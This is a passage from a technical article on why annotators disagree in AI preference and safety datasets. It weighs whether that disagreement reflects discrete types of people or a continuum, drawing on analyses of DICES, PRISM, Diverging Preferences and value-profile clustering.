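| Population | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement with oneself | Persistent disagreement | Best accuracy without knowing the person | Best accuracy knowing the person's rate |
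|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| Continuum | 49.5% | 37% | 0.25 | 55% | 72% |
| Two types | 49.5% | 37% | 0.25 | 55% | 75% |

A third judgment from each annotator hardly helps to tell the two populations apart. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator picks the cautious reply all three times is 27.0 percent with two types and 26.7 percent with the continuum. A researcher would need more than ten thousand annotators with three judgments each to distinguish them reliably.

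*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) uses the general principle behind this example. The chance of any particular record of d choices is a polynomial of degree d in the annotator's rate, so its average over the population depends only on the first d moments of the distribution of rates: the average rate, the average squared rate, and so on up to the average dth power. If two populations share these moments, data with d repeated choices per annotator cannot distinguish them, however many annotators there are. The types and the continuum above have the same first two moments and almost the same third.

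Aiyer and Shao want to rank language models by their average value to users. They show that the number of repetitions this requires grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two models. Finding gaps between people is harder because it depends on the shape of the whole distribution. There is also little data per person. For example, Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from different models, with about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

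With 20 comparable judgments per person, the types and the continuum look very different:

| Cautious choices out of 20 | Two types | Continuum |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 5% | 10% |
| 4–8 | 39% | 24% |
| 9–13 | 10% | 29% |
| 14–18 | 42% | 28% |
| 19–20 | 3% | 8% |

The population with types has fewer annotators in the middle than on either side, while the continuum has the most annotators there. A few dozen annotators would now be enough to tell the two populations apart.

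If the two types instead chose the cautious reply 60 and 40 percent of the time, the counts out of 20 would form a single hump around 10, because chance would scatter the members of each type across the gap. A single hump is therefore weak evidence against types unless each annotator has given many judgments. A valley between two peaks also does not prove that there are exactly two kinds of people, because a continuum can have many people near each of two peaks and fewer at every point between them.

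The calculation assumes that the 20 items are comparable, meaning that an annotator has the same chance of choosing cautiously on each one. In real datasets, some cautious replies are better written than others, and some questions call for more caution, so a researcher needs a model that accounts for differences between items as well as between people.

### Latent classes and latent traits

Statisticians have two standard families of models for such data. In a latent class model, each annotator belongs to one of K hidden classes, and the members of a class all have the same chance of choosing the cautious reply on a given item. A mixture reward model is a latent class model that uses a reward function for each class to determine these chances. In a latent trait model, annotators instead have positions on a continuous scale. A simple version is

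P(annotator i chooses the cautious reply on item j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the annotator's leaning towards caution and bⱼ is how strongly item j favours the blunt reply. Most researchers assume that θ follows a bell curve. The model may also include several traits, for example one for caution and another for length.

Researchers often choose the number of classes with a criterion such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). BIC is −2 times the logarithm of the maximum likelihood, plus a penalty equal to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of annotators. Lower values are better. The penalty discourages needless classes, but researchers who use it can still mistake a continuum for classes.

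Classes can approximate a continuum, much as a bar chart approximates a curve. A model with K classes can match the first 2K − 1 moments of any distribution of rates. If each annotator has given only three judgments, two classes can therefore fit data from the continuum above exactly, even though that population contains no types. One class, with 54 percent of the annotators, would have a rate of 78 percent, and the other would have a rate of 28 percent.

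If the researcher considered only models with classes, more data from each person would not correct the mistake of treating a continuum as types. If 100 annotators from the continuum gave 20 judgments each, BIC would usually favour three classes over two. With 1,000 annotators, it would favour at least four. Each additional class captures a little more of the curve, and in a larger sample the improvement outweighs BIC's penalty for adding a class. If the number of classes keeps rising with the sample size, the classes may be slices of a continuum.

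Including a continuous model in the comparison solves this problem. The Beta distribution has two parameters, compared with three for two classes and five for three classes. The comparison would favor the Beta distribution on the continuous data and two classes if the two types were real. The continuous model has to be flexible enough for a fair comparison, because a single bell curve may do worse than several classes simply because the true curve is lopsided or people vary along two traits. Correlations between items may not separate types from a continuum either, since a model with two classes can imply the same correlations as a model with one continuous trait.

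How the classes differ is further evidence. If a single trait underlies annotators' choices, dividing people along it produces classes that differ only by degree, such as one that is cautious on nearly everything, one in the middle and one that is mostly blunt. If one class is more cautious about careers and another is more cautious about politics, more than one trait must be involved. Even then, people could vary continuously on each trait rather than fall into types.

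Prediction can also help test whether annotators fall into discrete types. If they do, and a model has assigned an annotator to the right type, that person's earlier choices contain no further information about the next choice. If earlier choices still improve the prediction, the annotators within a type differ from one another.

Held-out accuracy can miss the difference between two groups and a continuum. Suppose a researcher splits the continuum at a rate of 50 percent and predicts that everyone above it will choose the cautious reply. People with rates of 55 and 95 percent get the same prediction, and knowing their exact rates would not change it. The two groups therefore reach the same 72 percent accuracy as a model with a separate rate for each person. The difference appears only when the researcher scores the predicted probabilities, for example by their logarithms, because such a score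 distinguishes a forecast of 55 percent from one of 95 percent.

Few developers of mixture models claim that their types are real. Chidambaram and colleagues write that preferences "most likely lie on a continuous spectrum" and defend discrete types as a standard approximation in psychometrics, economics and recommender systems.

### Disagreement that comes from the item or the task

Differences between annotators explain only part of their disagreement, since some items divide people far more than others. *Diverging Preferences* examined pairs on which annotators preferred different replies, leaving out those where everyone saw at most a slight difference. These contested pairs made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. The researchers used 100 of them from each dataset to develop a taxonomy of ten causes in four classes: an underspecified task, response style, refusals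 and errors. Three of the researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset to check their agreement.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: capabilities | 4% | 4% |
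| Refusals: one reply complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: both replies refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one pair can have several causes. They are also rough, since with 100 pairs a share of 38 percent has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. Agreement between the coders was moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was just under 0.6 in both datasets.

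Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one contested pair from MultiPref, the two replies to a question about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace were 356 and 53 words long. One underspecified task in HelpSteer2 was a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One reply described the server's qualities and the other imitated its command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

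*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreement results from individual predilections, not annotator errors. Its evidence against errors is stronger than its evidence for predilections. The researchers inferred causes from the prompts and replies, without following the same annotators across items or asking them to judge a pair again. Annotators may disagree about two replies of different lengths because some always want short answers, or because everyone finds that particular choice difficult. Even if some annotators consistently prefer short answers, the strength of that preference could vary along a continuum rather than divide them into types.

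The clusters found in a dataset may depend on how the responses in each pair differ. If many pairs contrast a refusal with an attempt to help, an algorithm may separate annotators by their attitude to refusals. If most pairs differ in length, it may separate annotators who like detail from those who do not. The same annotators could therefore form different clusters in the two cases without any change in their preferences.

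The form of the question also matters. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of replies from the data behind Anthropic's HH dataset. Two annotators judged each pair. They rated each reply separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two replies directly. Because they judged the same replies in both formats, the experiment could show whether the same pairs were controversial in both.

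Annotators mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. The correlation between the size of the disagreement on an item in one format and in the other was only 0.2. The overlap between the items with the largest disagreements in each format was 0.25, which is above chance but low. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items. This conclusion may be too strong. With only two annotators per item, one unusual judgment can make an item look controversial, so the correlation would be well below 1 even if the format had no effect.

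Their comparison of annotators with themselves casts more doubt on stable types. The preference implied by a person's ratings of two replies matched that person's direct choice 60 percent of the time, counting "no preference" as a possible answer. Two different annotators agreed 54 percent of the time when their preferences came from ratings and 59 percent when they compared the replies directly. Measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, annotators agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other, at 0.50 against 0.38 and 0.40 between different people.

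The format changed between the two judgments, so this is not a true retest. Annotators may have answered inconsistently, or they may have applied different standards when rating one reply and when choosing between two. A second round in the same format would separate these explanations. Until researchers run one, they cannot assume that clusters found in ratings or safety labels will reappear when the same people compare replies.

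## DICES: two clusters of annotators, strict and tolerant

DICES is better suited to a search for groups than most datasets because its annotators judged many of the same conversations. When researchers divided the annotators into two clusters, knowing a person's cluster gave more than half as much information about their other labels as knowing their own earlier labels did. The clusters differ mainly in how readily people call a reply unsafe. There could be two kinds of annotators, or the clustering algorithm could have split a continuous range of strictness in two.

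### How the annotators judged safety

Aroyo and colleagues drew both parts of DICES from the same collection of about 8,000 conversations, each at most five turns long. For the larger part, they chose 990 conversations to cover different levels of provocation and recruited annotators in the United States and India. For the smaller part, they used 350 conversations and recruited annotators only in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each of twelve combinations of age group and race or ethnicity.

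Annotators answered 16 questions about each reply in DICES-350 and 24 in DICES-990, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of content policy. They answered each question with yes, no or unsure. An annotator's overall label for a reply is "unsafe" if any answer is yes, "unsure" if there is no yes but at least one unsure, and "safe" if every answer is no. In DICES-350, just over 60 percent of the overall labels are safe, 33 percent are unsafe and 6 percent are unsure.

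This rule magnifies small differences in caution. Suppose one annotator answers yes to each of the 24 questions 1 percent of the time and another 3 percent of the time, and that the answers are independent. The more tolerant annotator would label 21 percent of replies unsafe, and the stricter one 52 percent. Real answers are correlated, so the effect is probably weaker, but two people who agree on nearly every question can still give very different overall labels.

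Any two annotators in DICES-350 judged the same 350 conversations. In DICES-990, the average annotator judged about 417 conversations, so two annotators would share about 176 if the conversations were assigned at random. A clustering algorithm therefore has hundreds of labels from each annotator and can compare annotators on the same conversations.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 13 annotators from DICES-990 and 19 from DICES-350 for poor work. Warning signs included very short working times and the same label for every conversation. But someone who calls everything safe may be careless or just very tolerant. Removing annotators who gave only one label cuts off the ends of the strictness scale, while less extreme cases of carelessness probably remain in the data.

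Trust and safety experts, who also labelled the 350 conversations, were stricter than the annotators as a group. Their labels differed from the annotators' majority on 34 percent of the conversations. The experts called 30 percent of the conversations unsafe where the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened for only 4 percent.

### Demographic differences

The designers of DICES were mainly interested in demographic groups. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, reported a pilot in which 96 annotators labelled the 990 conversations, with 40 people per conversation. Four months later, they repeated it with 96 annotators, 19 of whom had taken part in the first round. The two rounds had 173 different annotators in total, the same number as DICES-990.

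The pilot measured the distance between two annotators on a conversation as the share of the 72 entries in their coded answers that differed. Each changed answer alters two entries, so the average distance of 0.0465 means that two annotators answered about 1.7 of the 24 questions differently. The average was about 1.1 questions among American annotators, 2.3 among Indian annotators, 1.3 among women and 2.1 among men.

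Annotators in a group can differ little from each other because they rarely answer yes, even if they don't share an outlook. If two people each answered yes to a random 2 percent of the questions, they would differ on 0.9 questions on average. At 5 percent, they would differ on 2.3. The gap between American and Indian annotators could therefore arise simply because Indian annotators flagged more problems.

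The 19 people who took part twice were retested after four months, which is rare in this field. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, including one who did so 3,199 times, and the other eight did so fewer than ten times. These counts cover 25 questions per conversation, including one about whether the conversation was comprehensible. Aroyo and colleagues do not report how many answers each person repeated, so we cannot convert the counts into rates or tell from them how much disagreement between annotators would persist. The counts do suggest that consistency varies a great deal from person to person.

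In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) compared agreement within a demographic group with agreement between its members and everyone else. They measured both on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, then divided the first by the second. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To see which ratios might be due to chance, they shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and recalculated the ratio after each shuffle.

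They applied this to the 104 annotators of DICES-350, divided into 20 overlapping groups by age, gender, race or ethnicity, and the combination of race and gender. The ratio was significant at the 5 percent level for six groups. The test counts only the tail on the same side as the observed value, so about one group in ten, or two of the 20, would pass by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, only the ratio for the group of nine White men was still significant.

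The White men's agreement was 0.218 with each other and 0.173 with everyone else, a ratio of 1.26. This means they disagreed with each other 78 percent as often as expected by chance, and with other annotators 83 percent as often. So even the most distinctive group still had most of the disagreement expected by chance. White men stood out partly for their tolerance. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the group's cohesion to a preference for safe over unsafe labels of nearly 3 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 in the whole pool.

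Asian women were at the other extreme, agreeing less with each other (0.073) than with everyone else (0.134). This result was not significant after the correction, but it suggests that people in the same demographic group may have little in common as annotators.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, used both parts of the dataset, with 252 annotators and 1,340 conversations. Their Bayesian multilevel models predict a label from the annotator's demographics, a number for how strict that annotator is in general, and a number for how unsafe annotators in general find the conversation. These are latent trait models, which assume that strictness is continuous and follows a bell curve, so their results cannot show whether it is continuous.

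Neither race or ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were substantially less likely than White annotators to call a reply safe. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call one unsafe. Age also mattered, but according to the paper's text older annotators gave fewer safe labels, while according to a figure caption they gave fewer unsafe ones.

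Demographics add little once a model includes differences between individual annotators. With only the numbers for each annotator and each conversation, the model accounted for 58.8 percent of the variance on the underlying safety scale. Adding demographics, their combinations and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4 percent.

The added predictors look much stronger when considered separately from the individual numbers, accounting for about 30 percent of the variance. But this figure includes the phase of data collection, which was associated with the largest differences. The last phase had different conversations and mostly different people, so the full 30 percent can't be attributed to demographics. Homan and colleagues also checked their predictions by leaving out one label at a time. The model could still estimate a person's strictness from their other labels, so this check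 doesn't measure how well demographics would predict a new person's labels.

### Value profiles and usable information

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested predictions for new people in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They compared several ways of describing an annotator to a language model, including demographics and a sample of the person's earlier labels. They also introduced the value profile, a short plain-English list of values that might explain how someone labels.

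One language model, the encoder, writes these profiles. It reads some of an annotator's labels and lists the values or beliefs the person may hold. A second model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new item, then gives a probability for each possible label. In the main experiments, the encoder was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the decoder was the smaller Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters. Sorensen and colleagues trained only the decoder, because training the encoder too could have turned the profiles from readable descriptions into a code that only the models could interpret.

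They measured the value of a description by how much it improves the decoder's predictions. The loss for one label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to it, the same kind of penalty as in training a reward model. The usable information in a description is then

usable information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

The gain is measured in nats. If a description raises the probability of the label an annotator gave from 50 to 60 percent, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, a gain of 0.18 nats. Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each kind of description, including one given no information about the annotator. The measure depends on what the decoder can use, so a better model might extract more from the same description.

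Each decoder was trained on half of the annotators and tested on the other half, in each of five random splits. Each annotator's labels were also divided into two parts, one for writing the profile and one for checking predictions. On DICES, most of the test conversations also appeared in the training data with labels from other annotators, so the test measures how well the method handles new annotators, not new conversations.

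### What the clusters contain

Sorensen and colleagues then asked how much of this information remains when many annotators have to share a profile. Their clustering algorithm has four steps:

1. Take 100 value profiles at random as candidates. For every conversation and every candidate, the decoder predicts the labels of a person with that profile.
2. For each annotator in the training half, add up the loss under each candidate over the labels available for fitting.
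3. Choose two, four or eight candidates that give a low total loss when each annotator gets whichever of them fits best. The algorithm replaces one chosen profile at a time until no replacement helps.
4. Assign each new annotator to the chosen profile that best fits the labels this person has already given.

A new decoder then learns to predict labels from the shared profile alone. This is hard assignment, as in the objective of Park and colleagues, except that each cluster has a text profile instead of a reward function.

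For DICES, Sorensen and colleagues used the 990 conversations and 160 annotators. These were the results for the held-out half:

| What the decoder knows about the annotator | Accuracy | Usable information (nats) | Share of the information from 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.8% | 0 | 0% |
| All demographics | 71.6% | 0.002 | 2% |
| Own value profile | 75.7% | 0.074 | 71% |
| One of two clusters | 75.6% | 0.064 | 60% |
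| One of four clusters | 76.4% | 0.093 | 88% |
| One of eight clusters | 76.9% | 0.098 | 93% |
| 16 of the person's own labels | 77.0% | 0.105 | 100% |

These results are good evidence that annotators differ in ways that carry over from one conversation to another. An annotator's earlier labels help the decoder predict their labels on other conversations, even though it never saw that annotator in training. The effect is moderate, with 16 earlier labels raising the typical probability of the correct answer from 51 to 57 percent.

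Sorensen and colleagues write that eight clusters roughly match individual profiles, but in the table even four clusters do better. Gemini infers each individual profile of a person's values, but the profile isn't tested on that person's labels before the decoder uses it. A shared profile is chosen for a person because it predicts their actual labels better than the other shared profiles do. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of this check, not that people within a cluster are as similar as their individual profiles would suggest. On DICES, individual profiles from weaker encoders did worse than no profile at all, with shares of −14 and −36 percent.

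The 93 percent figure also has a low reference point, because it compares the clusters with what the decoder learned from only 16 of a person's labels, although the average annotator gave about 400. According to the technical details, the profiles and the assignment of people to clusters both use all the labels available for fitting, which would be about 200 per person on average. Usable information was still rising, from 0.089 nats with eight labels to 0.105 with 16, so a model that read 200 might find individual differences that eight clusters miss.

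With two clusters, the tolerant profile includes a high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity. The strict profile includes a strong reaction to overt negativity and sensitivity to unintended harm. Sorensen and colleagues interpret the difference as overall sensitivity to toxicity. Other parts of the profiles hardly differ. For example, both describe annotators who put intention before impact, and the strict profile also includes tolerance for bluntness.

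The profiles are more specific with eight clusters. One describes strong reactions to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and another describes discomfort with sexual topics alongside tolerance for sarcasm. If these descriptions are accurate, annotators differ in what worries them as well as in how easily they worry. But the appendix prints identical profiles for DICES, a dataset of hate speech and a survey of British political opinions. These profiles contain the phrases that the main text quotes for DICES but not those it quotes for hate speech, so they probably belong to DICES and were printed for the other two by mistake.

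The clusters have little to do with demographics. When Sorensen and colleagues compared the four clusters by gender, country, race, age and education, each cluster drew almost evenly from every group. Country was the most informative single characteristic, but it provided only 0.002 nats of information, compared with 0.064 nats from knowing which of two clusters an annotator belonged to.

### Why significant group differences predict individuals poorly

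The tiny contribution of demographics is compatible with the significant differences between groups found with GRASP and the multilevel models. A significance test checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would produce, but the accuracy of a prediction also depends on how much people vary around those averages.

Suppose there are two demographic groups of 80 annotators each. Members of one group label 30 percent of replies unsafe on average, and members of the other label 36 percent. Within each group, individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A difference this large between the group averages would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time. Yet a randomly chosen member of the stricter group would be stricter than a randomly chosen member of the other group only 61 percent of the time.

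Without an annotator's group, a model would predict a 33 percent chance of an unsafe label. Given the group, it would predict 30 or 36 percent, which improves its predictions by 0.002 nats, the same as all the demographics in DICES. Accuracy would not change, because "safe" remains the best guess for both groups. Each annotator's own rate of unsafe labels would improve predictions by about 0.055 nats, or 27 times as much.

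A larger sample makes even smaller differences significant. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed 4,309 people who had rated social media comments for offensiveness. Among annotators aged 18 to 30, agreement was 0.115 with each other and 0.107 with everyone else. The ratio of 1.07 remained significant after correction for multiple tests, although such a small difference would hardly help predict a young person's rating.

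Groups can differ much more on particular conversations. In an example from Homan and colleagues, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70 percent called the reply unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White annotators. About a third of each group disagreed with the group's majority. Guessing that each annotator gave the majority answer for their race would be right for 67 percent of these 48 people, compared with 52 percent for guessing that everyone gave the overall majority answer.

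That is a real improvement, but Homan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration. Only about a fifth of the conversations in DICES-350 concern race, so averaging over all of them dilutes such effects. Each of Sorensen and colleagues' decoders was also trained on only about 80 of the DICES annotators, too few to learn much about combinations such as South Asian women. The figure of 0.002 nats therefore means that demographics were nearly useless to this model on the average conversation, but they could still matter in some cases.

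### Clusters in other datasets

Demographics were much more useful for OpinionQA, a dataset of answers to American opinion surveys. Sorensen and colleagues used one survey wave with 77 questions and about 10,000 respondents. They also tried the clustering on a dataset of online comments labelled for hate speech and on ValuePrism, which contains moral judgments. The table shows information as a share of what the decoder gained from a sample of each person's own answers (up to 16 answers for DICES and up to 32 for the other datasets).

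| Dataset | Answers per person | Two clusters | Four clusters | Eight clusters | Own value profile | All demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | About 400 | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% | 2% |
| OpinionQA | About 73 | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% | 81% |
| Hate speech | About 43 | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% | 4% |
| ValuePrism | About 44 | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% | None recorded |

In OpinionQA, one of the two clusters consists almost entirely of people who call themselves conservative, and most people in the other call themselves liberal. The algorithm never saw anyone's ideology, so it can recover a demographic division when there is one that matters. This makes the lack of such a division in DICES more convincing. (Sorensen and colleagues' text gives a share of 51 percent for two clusters in OpinionQA, not the 56 percent in their detailed results, but the difference does not affect the argument.)

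Clusters that follow ideology do not show that there are two types of respondents. People can be slightly or very conservative, so the clusters may only separate the two halves of a political scale. The gain from self-reported ideology was 0.091 nats, compared with 0.088 from two clusters and 0.109 from four.

Two clusters did not help for hate speech or ValuePrism, and eight clusters kept less than half of the information. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have failed to find the best clusters, or that the differences may be harder to divide into a few categories. The amount of data may also matter, because DICES has almost ten times as many labels per person as either of these datasets, so the algorithm can assign its annotators more reliably.

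Sorensen and colleagues treated each of about 4,500 values, rights and duties in ValuePrism, such as the duty to protect others or the right to privacy, as a separate annotator whose labels were the moral judgments that follow from it. The result is not direct evidence about people, but it is a useful comparison because we would not expect thousands of different values to form just two clusters, and they did not.

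The method was also applied to PRISM and the British opinion survey, but the results were too noisy for a reliable comparison because each dataset had fewer than 10,000 ratings.

### A few modes or one scale

Sorensen and colleagues infer from the results for DICES and OpinionQA that "perhaps most raters fall into one of very few 'modes' of agreement", though they present the clusters as suggestive. If the inference were right, it would support the central assumption of mixture reward models. But a few clusters can preserve most of the information about a population even if the population has no modes.

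Suppose that strictness follows a normal distribution, with most annotators near the middle and no gaps. The best split into two groups is at the average. Replacing each annotator's strictness with their group's average then preserves 64 percent of the variance. The best split into four groups preserves 88 percent, and the best split into eight preserves 97 percent.

| Number of groups | DICES: information kept | OpinionQA: information kept | Normal distribution: variance kept |
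|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 56% | 64% |
| 4 | 88% | 69% | 88% |
| 8 | 93% | 77% | 97% |

The figures for DICES are close to those for the normal distribution. However, the two sets of figures are in different units, variance and usable information, and the 100 percent for DICES refers to a sample of 16 labels, not to everything about a person. The comparison shows that a continuum with no gaps can produce a pattern very similar to the one in DICES, so the pattern does not require distinct types of annotators. It does not show that strictness is normally distributed.

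The share of variance that a few clusters keep may depend more on how many ways people differ than on whether they form types. If people varied continuously along two independent and equally important traits, the best split into two clusters would keep 32 percent of the variance. With ten such traits, it would keep 6 percent. The results for hate speech and ValuePrism could therefore be weaker because people differ on more traits, and the DICES result strong because one trait dominates. The share would not show whether there are gaps between people in either case.

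The increase from two to four clusters is more informative. It lowered the average loss from 0.605 to 0.576, with margins of error of 0.012 and 0.015. If the annotators in DICES belonged to exactly two types, two clusters would capture nearly all their lasting differences, and adding more would not help. Assigning some annotators to the wrong cluster would reduce the share of those differences that two clusters capture, but it would not easily explain why four clusters did so much better. The result counts against exactly two types, though not decisively.

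The data do not rule out four types in the same way. Going from four clusters to eight lowered the loss only from 0.576 to 0.570, well within the margins of error. Four real types would produce such a plateau, but so would a continuum, because each further division of a scale brings a smaller gain.

DICES-350 allows a more direct test because all its annotators judged the same 350 conversations. A researcher could plot the percentage of conversations each person called unsafe. Chance would shift an individual's percentage by only about 2.5 points, too little to hide a large gap between strict and tolerant people. The researcher could then fit latent class and latent trait models to all the labels to check whether any groups remain after allowing for general strictness.

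### Why an annotator might look strict

Even a clear gap in strictness would not necessarily help a mixture reward model, because general strictness cancels out in pairwise comparisons. Suppose two annotators rank ten replies the same way by harmfulness, but the strict one labels the worst six unsafe and the tolerant one labels only the worst two unsafe. They disagree on four labels, but a single reward function would fit both rankings.

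Tolerance may also reflect inattention. An annotator who wants to finish quickly can answer no to all 24 questions about a conversation, which labels it safe. Aroyo and colleagues removed the most obvious cases, but someone who did this for a third of the conversations might remain in the data and look tolerant. The published dataset includes working times only for DICES-350, so other researchers cannot use them to check Sorensen and colleagues' clusters, which came from the 990 conversations.

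Misunderstanding the task could instead make annotators look strict. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a study of the labels in DICES-350, reports that annotators misread the instructions and labelled the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's last reply. In DICES, the user was usually trying to provoke the chatbot, so a conversation can contain offensive remarks even if the last reply is harmless. Someone who judged the whole conversation would therefore label more conversations unsafe. Two of the eight profiles that Sorensen and colleagues found also mention a focus on the last turn or statement, as the instructions asked.

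The same study also found disagreements that were about standards. When the chatbot changed the subject without refusing the user's request or contradicting the user, some annotators considered this insufficient and called the reply unsafe. Annotators also objected to follow-up questions from the chatbot, especially those that encouraged the user to keep discussing a controversial topic. A developer might well want to know about these views.

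Misreading the instructions is one of the few explanations that could produce a real gap between strict and tolerant annotators, because people judge either the last reply or the whole conversation. The resulting clusters would be discrete and stable, and they would predict labels on new conversations. But the strict cluster would be the annotators who judged the whole conversation, so a reward model trained on their labels would learn to penalize the chatbot for what the user had said.

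## PRISM: many people, few shared items, and ratings that change on repetition

In DICES, a small number of annotators judged many of the same conversations. PRISM has 1,500 annotators, but each wrote their own prompts, so two of them hardly ever judged the same reply. The dataset shows how widely people's requests and scores vary, but it is poorly suited to finding groups of annotators. It also contains some accidental repeats, where one person scored the same reply to the same message more than once. Some of those scores changed a lot, which could mean that the annotators had no stable preference, or only that the repeats were a poor way to test for one.

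### A survey and six conversations

Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers from 75 countries in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They matched two samples of at least 300 people each to the British and American censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. The other annotators came from smaller studies in 33 countries. The full sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

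Annotators first completed a survey about their background. They also described their values in a few sentences and wrote how they thought a language model should behave, including anything it should avoid. Many wanted it to be factual, professional, human-like or harmless.

The survey then asked how important various qualities were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Annotators largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89. They disagreed much more about whether models should align with their values. Ratings for that item averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, and Kirk and colleagues describe their distribution as almost normal. This distribution looks more like a continuum than two distinct groups, but each person answered only once. Survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing a reply, so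 they are a poor substitute for observed choices.

Each annotator was then supposed to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something related to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message in about 50 words or fewer. The annotator scored each reply with a slider that did not show the number. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation and gave two replies to each later message for the annotator to score.

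Kirk and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies. The average annotator sent 18 messages across about five conversations. More than half of the scores are for replies to later messages, where both replies came from the same model and tended to be similar.

### Topics and model rankings

Kirk and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the opening messages into 22 topics, leaving out the 30 percent that fitted no topic. They then estimated how gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion affected the chance that someone would raise each topic. After controlling for conversation type, 11 percent of the estimated effects were significant at the 1 percent level, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance.

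Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men, and older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same things. Kirk and colleagues found that 84 percent of small sets of very similar messages were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them.

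To compare preferences, PRISM ranked the 21 models by how often each model's replies beat those of others, using data from 1,246 people with equal numbers of conversations of each type. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than among all annotators. A small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa.

Part of these regional shifts could be due to chance, because models with nearly equal scores can easily change places. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, almost any of the top ten models could come out ahead. The British and American samples made up at least 600 of the 1,500 annotators, which left at most 900 for all other regions combined.

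The subject of the conversation also affected the rankings. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where people could choose any subject, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. The same people held both kinds of conversation, so differences between people cannot explain this. Two groups with identical tastes could therefore rank the models differently if they asked about different things.

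In the American sample, annotators chose the most popular model 45 percent of the time when it competed with three others picked at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone, but annotators with identical tastes could also produce this figure. Suppose they all had the same reward function, and the most popular model's replies had a reward 0.9 higher than those of three equally good competitors. Under the Bradley-Terry rule for four options, they would choose the most popular model with probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 3), or 45 percent.

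Another PRISM experiment did find group differences. Models chosen by 100 White Americans were worse for non-White Americans than models chosen by 100 people from the representative sample, although they seemed slightly better for the population as a whole. This is a reason to recruit a representative sample, but such an average difference can arise even if annotators don't fall into separate types.

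Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the form of a reply explained its score. Longer replies, numbered lists and a question at the end raised scores, while refusals and line breaks lowered them. Together, the features they tested explained only 6 percent of the variance in scores. The remaining 94 percent includes differences in people's tastes, the quality of the individual replies and chance, so it can't be used to measure how much tastes differ. Kirk and colleagues leave separating the effects of individual annotators, models and conversations to future research.

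### Why the annotators are hard to cluster

The simplest way to compare two annotators is to look at items they both judged. PRISM contains sets of people who asked nearly the same question, including seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that preferences still differed within such sets. But each person saw replies from only about four of the 21 models. If those models were chosen at random, two people who asked the same question would have shared 0.76 models on average, and even a shared model could have given them different replies.

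The models are PRISM's closest equivalent to shared items. The average annotator rated 14 of the 21, so any two annotators would have about nine in common. However, each annotator scored only one or two opening replies from a given model, always to their own messages. A low score could reflect the person's taste, a difficult question or one bad reply.

Annotators also use the slider differently. One person's 70 may express the same opinion as another's 50, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are less comparable between people than rankings. A researcher can avoid this by comparing only the replies that one person scored together. That leaves about five opening comparisons per person, because the later ones involve two similar replies from the same model.

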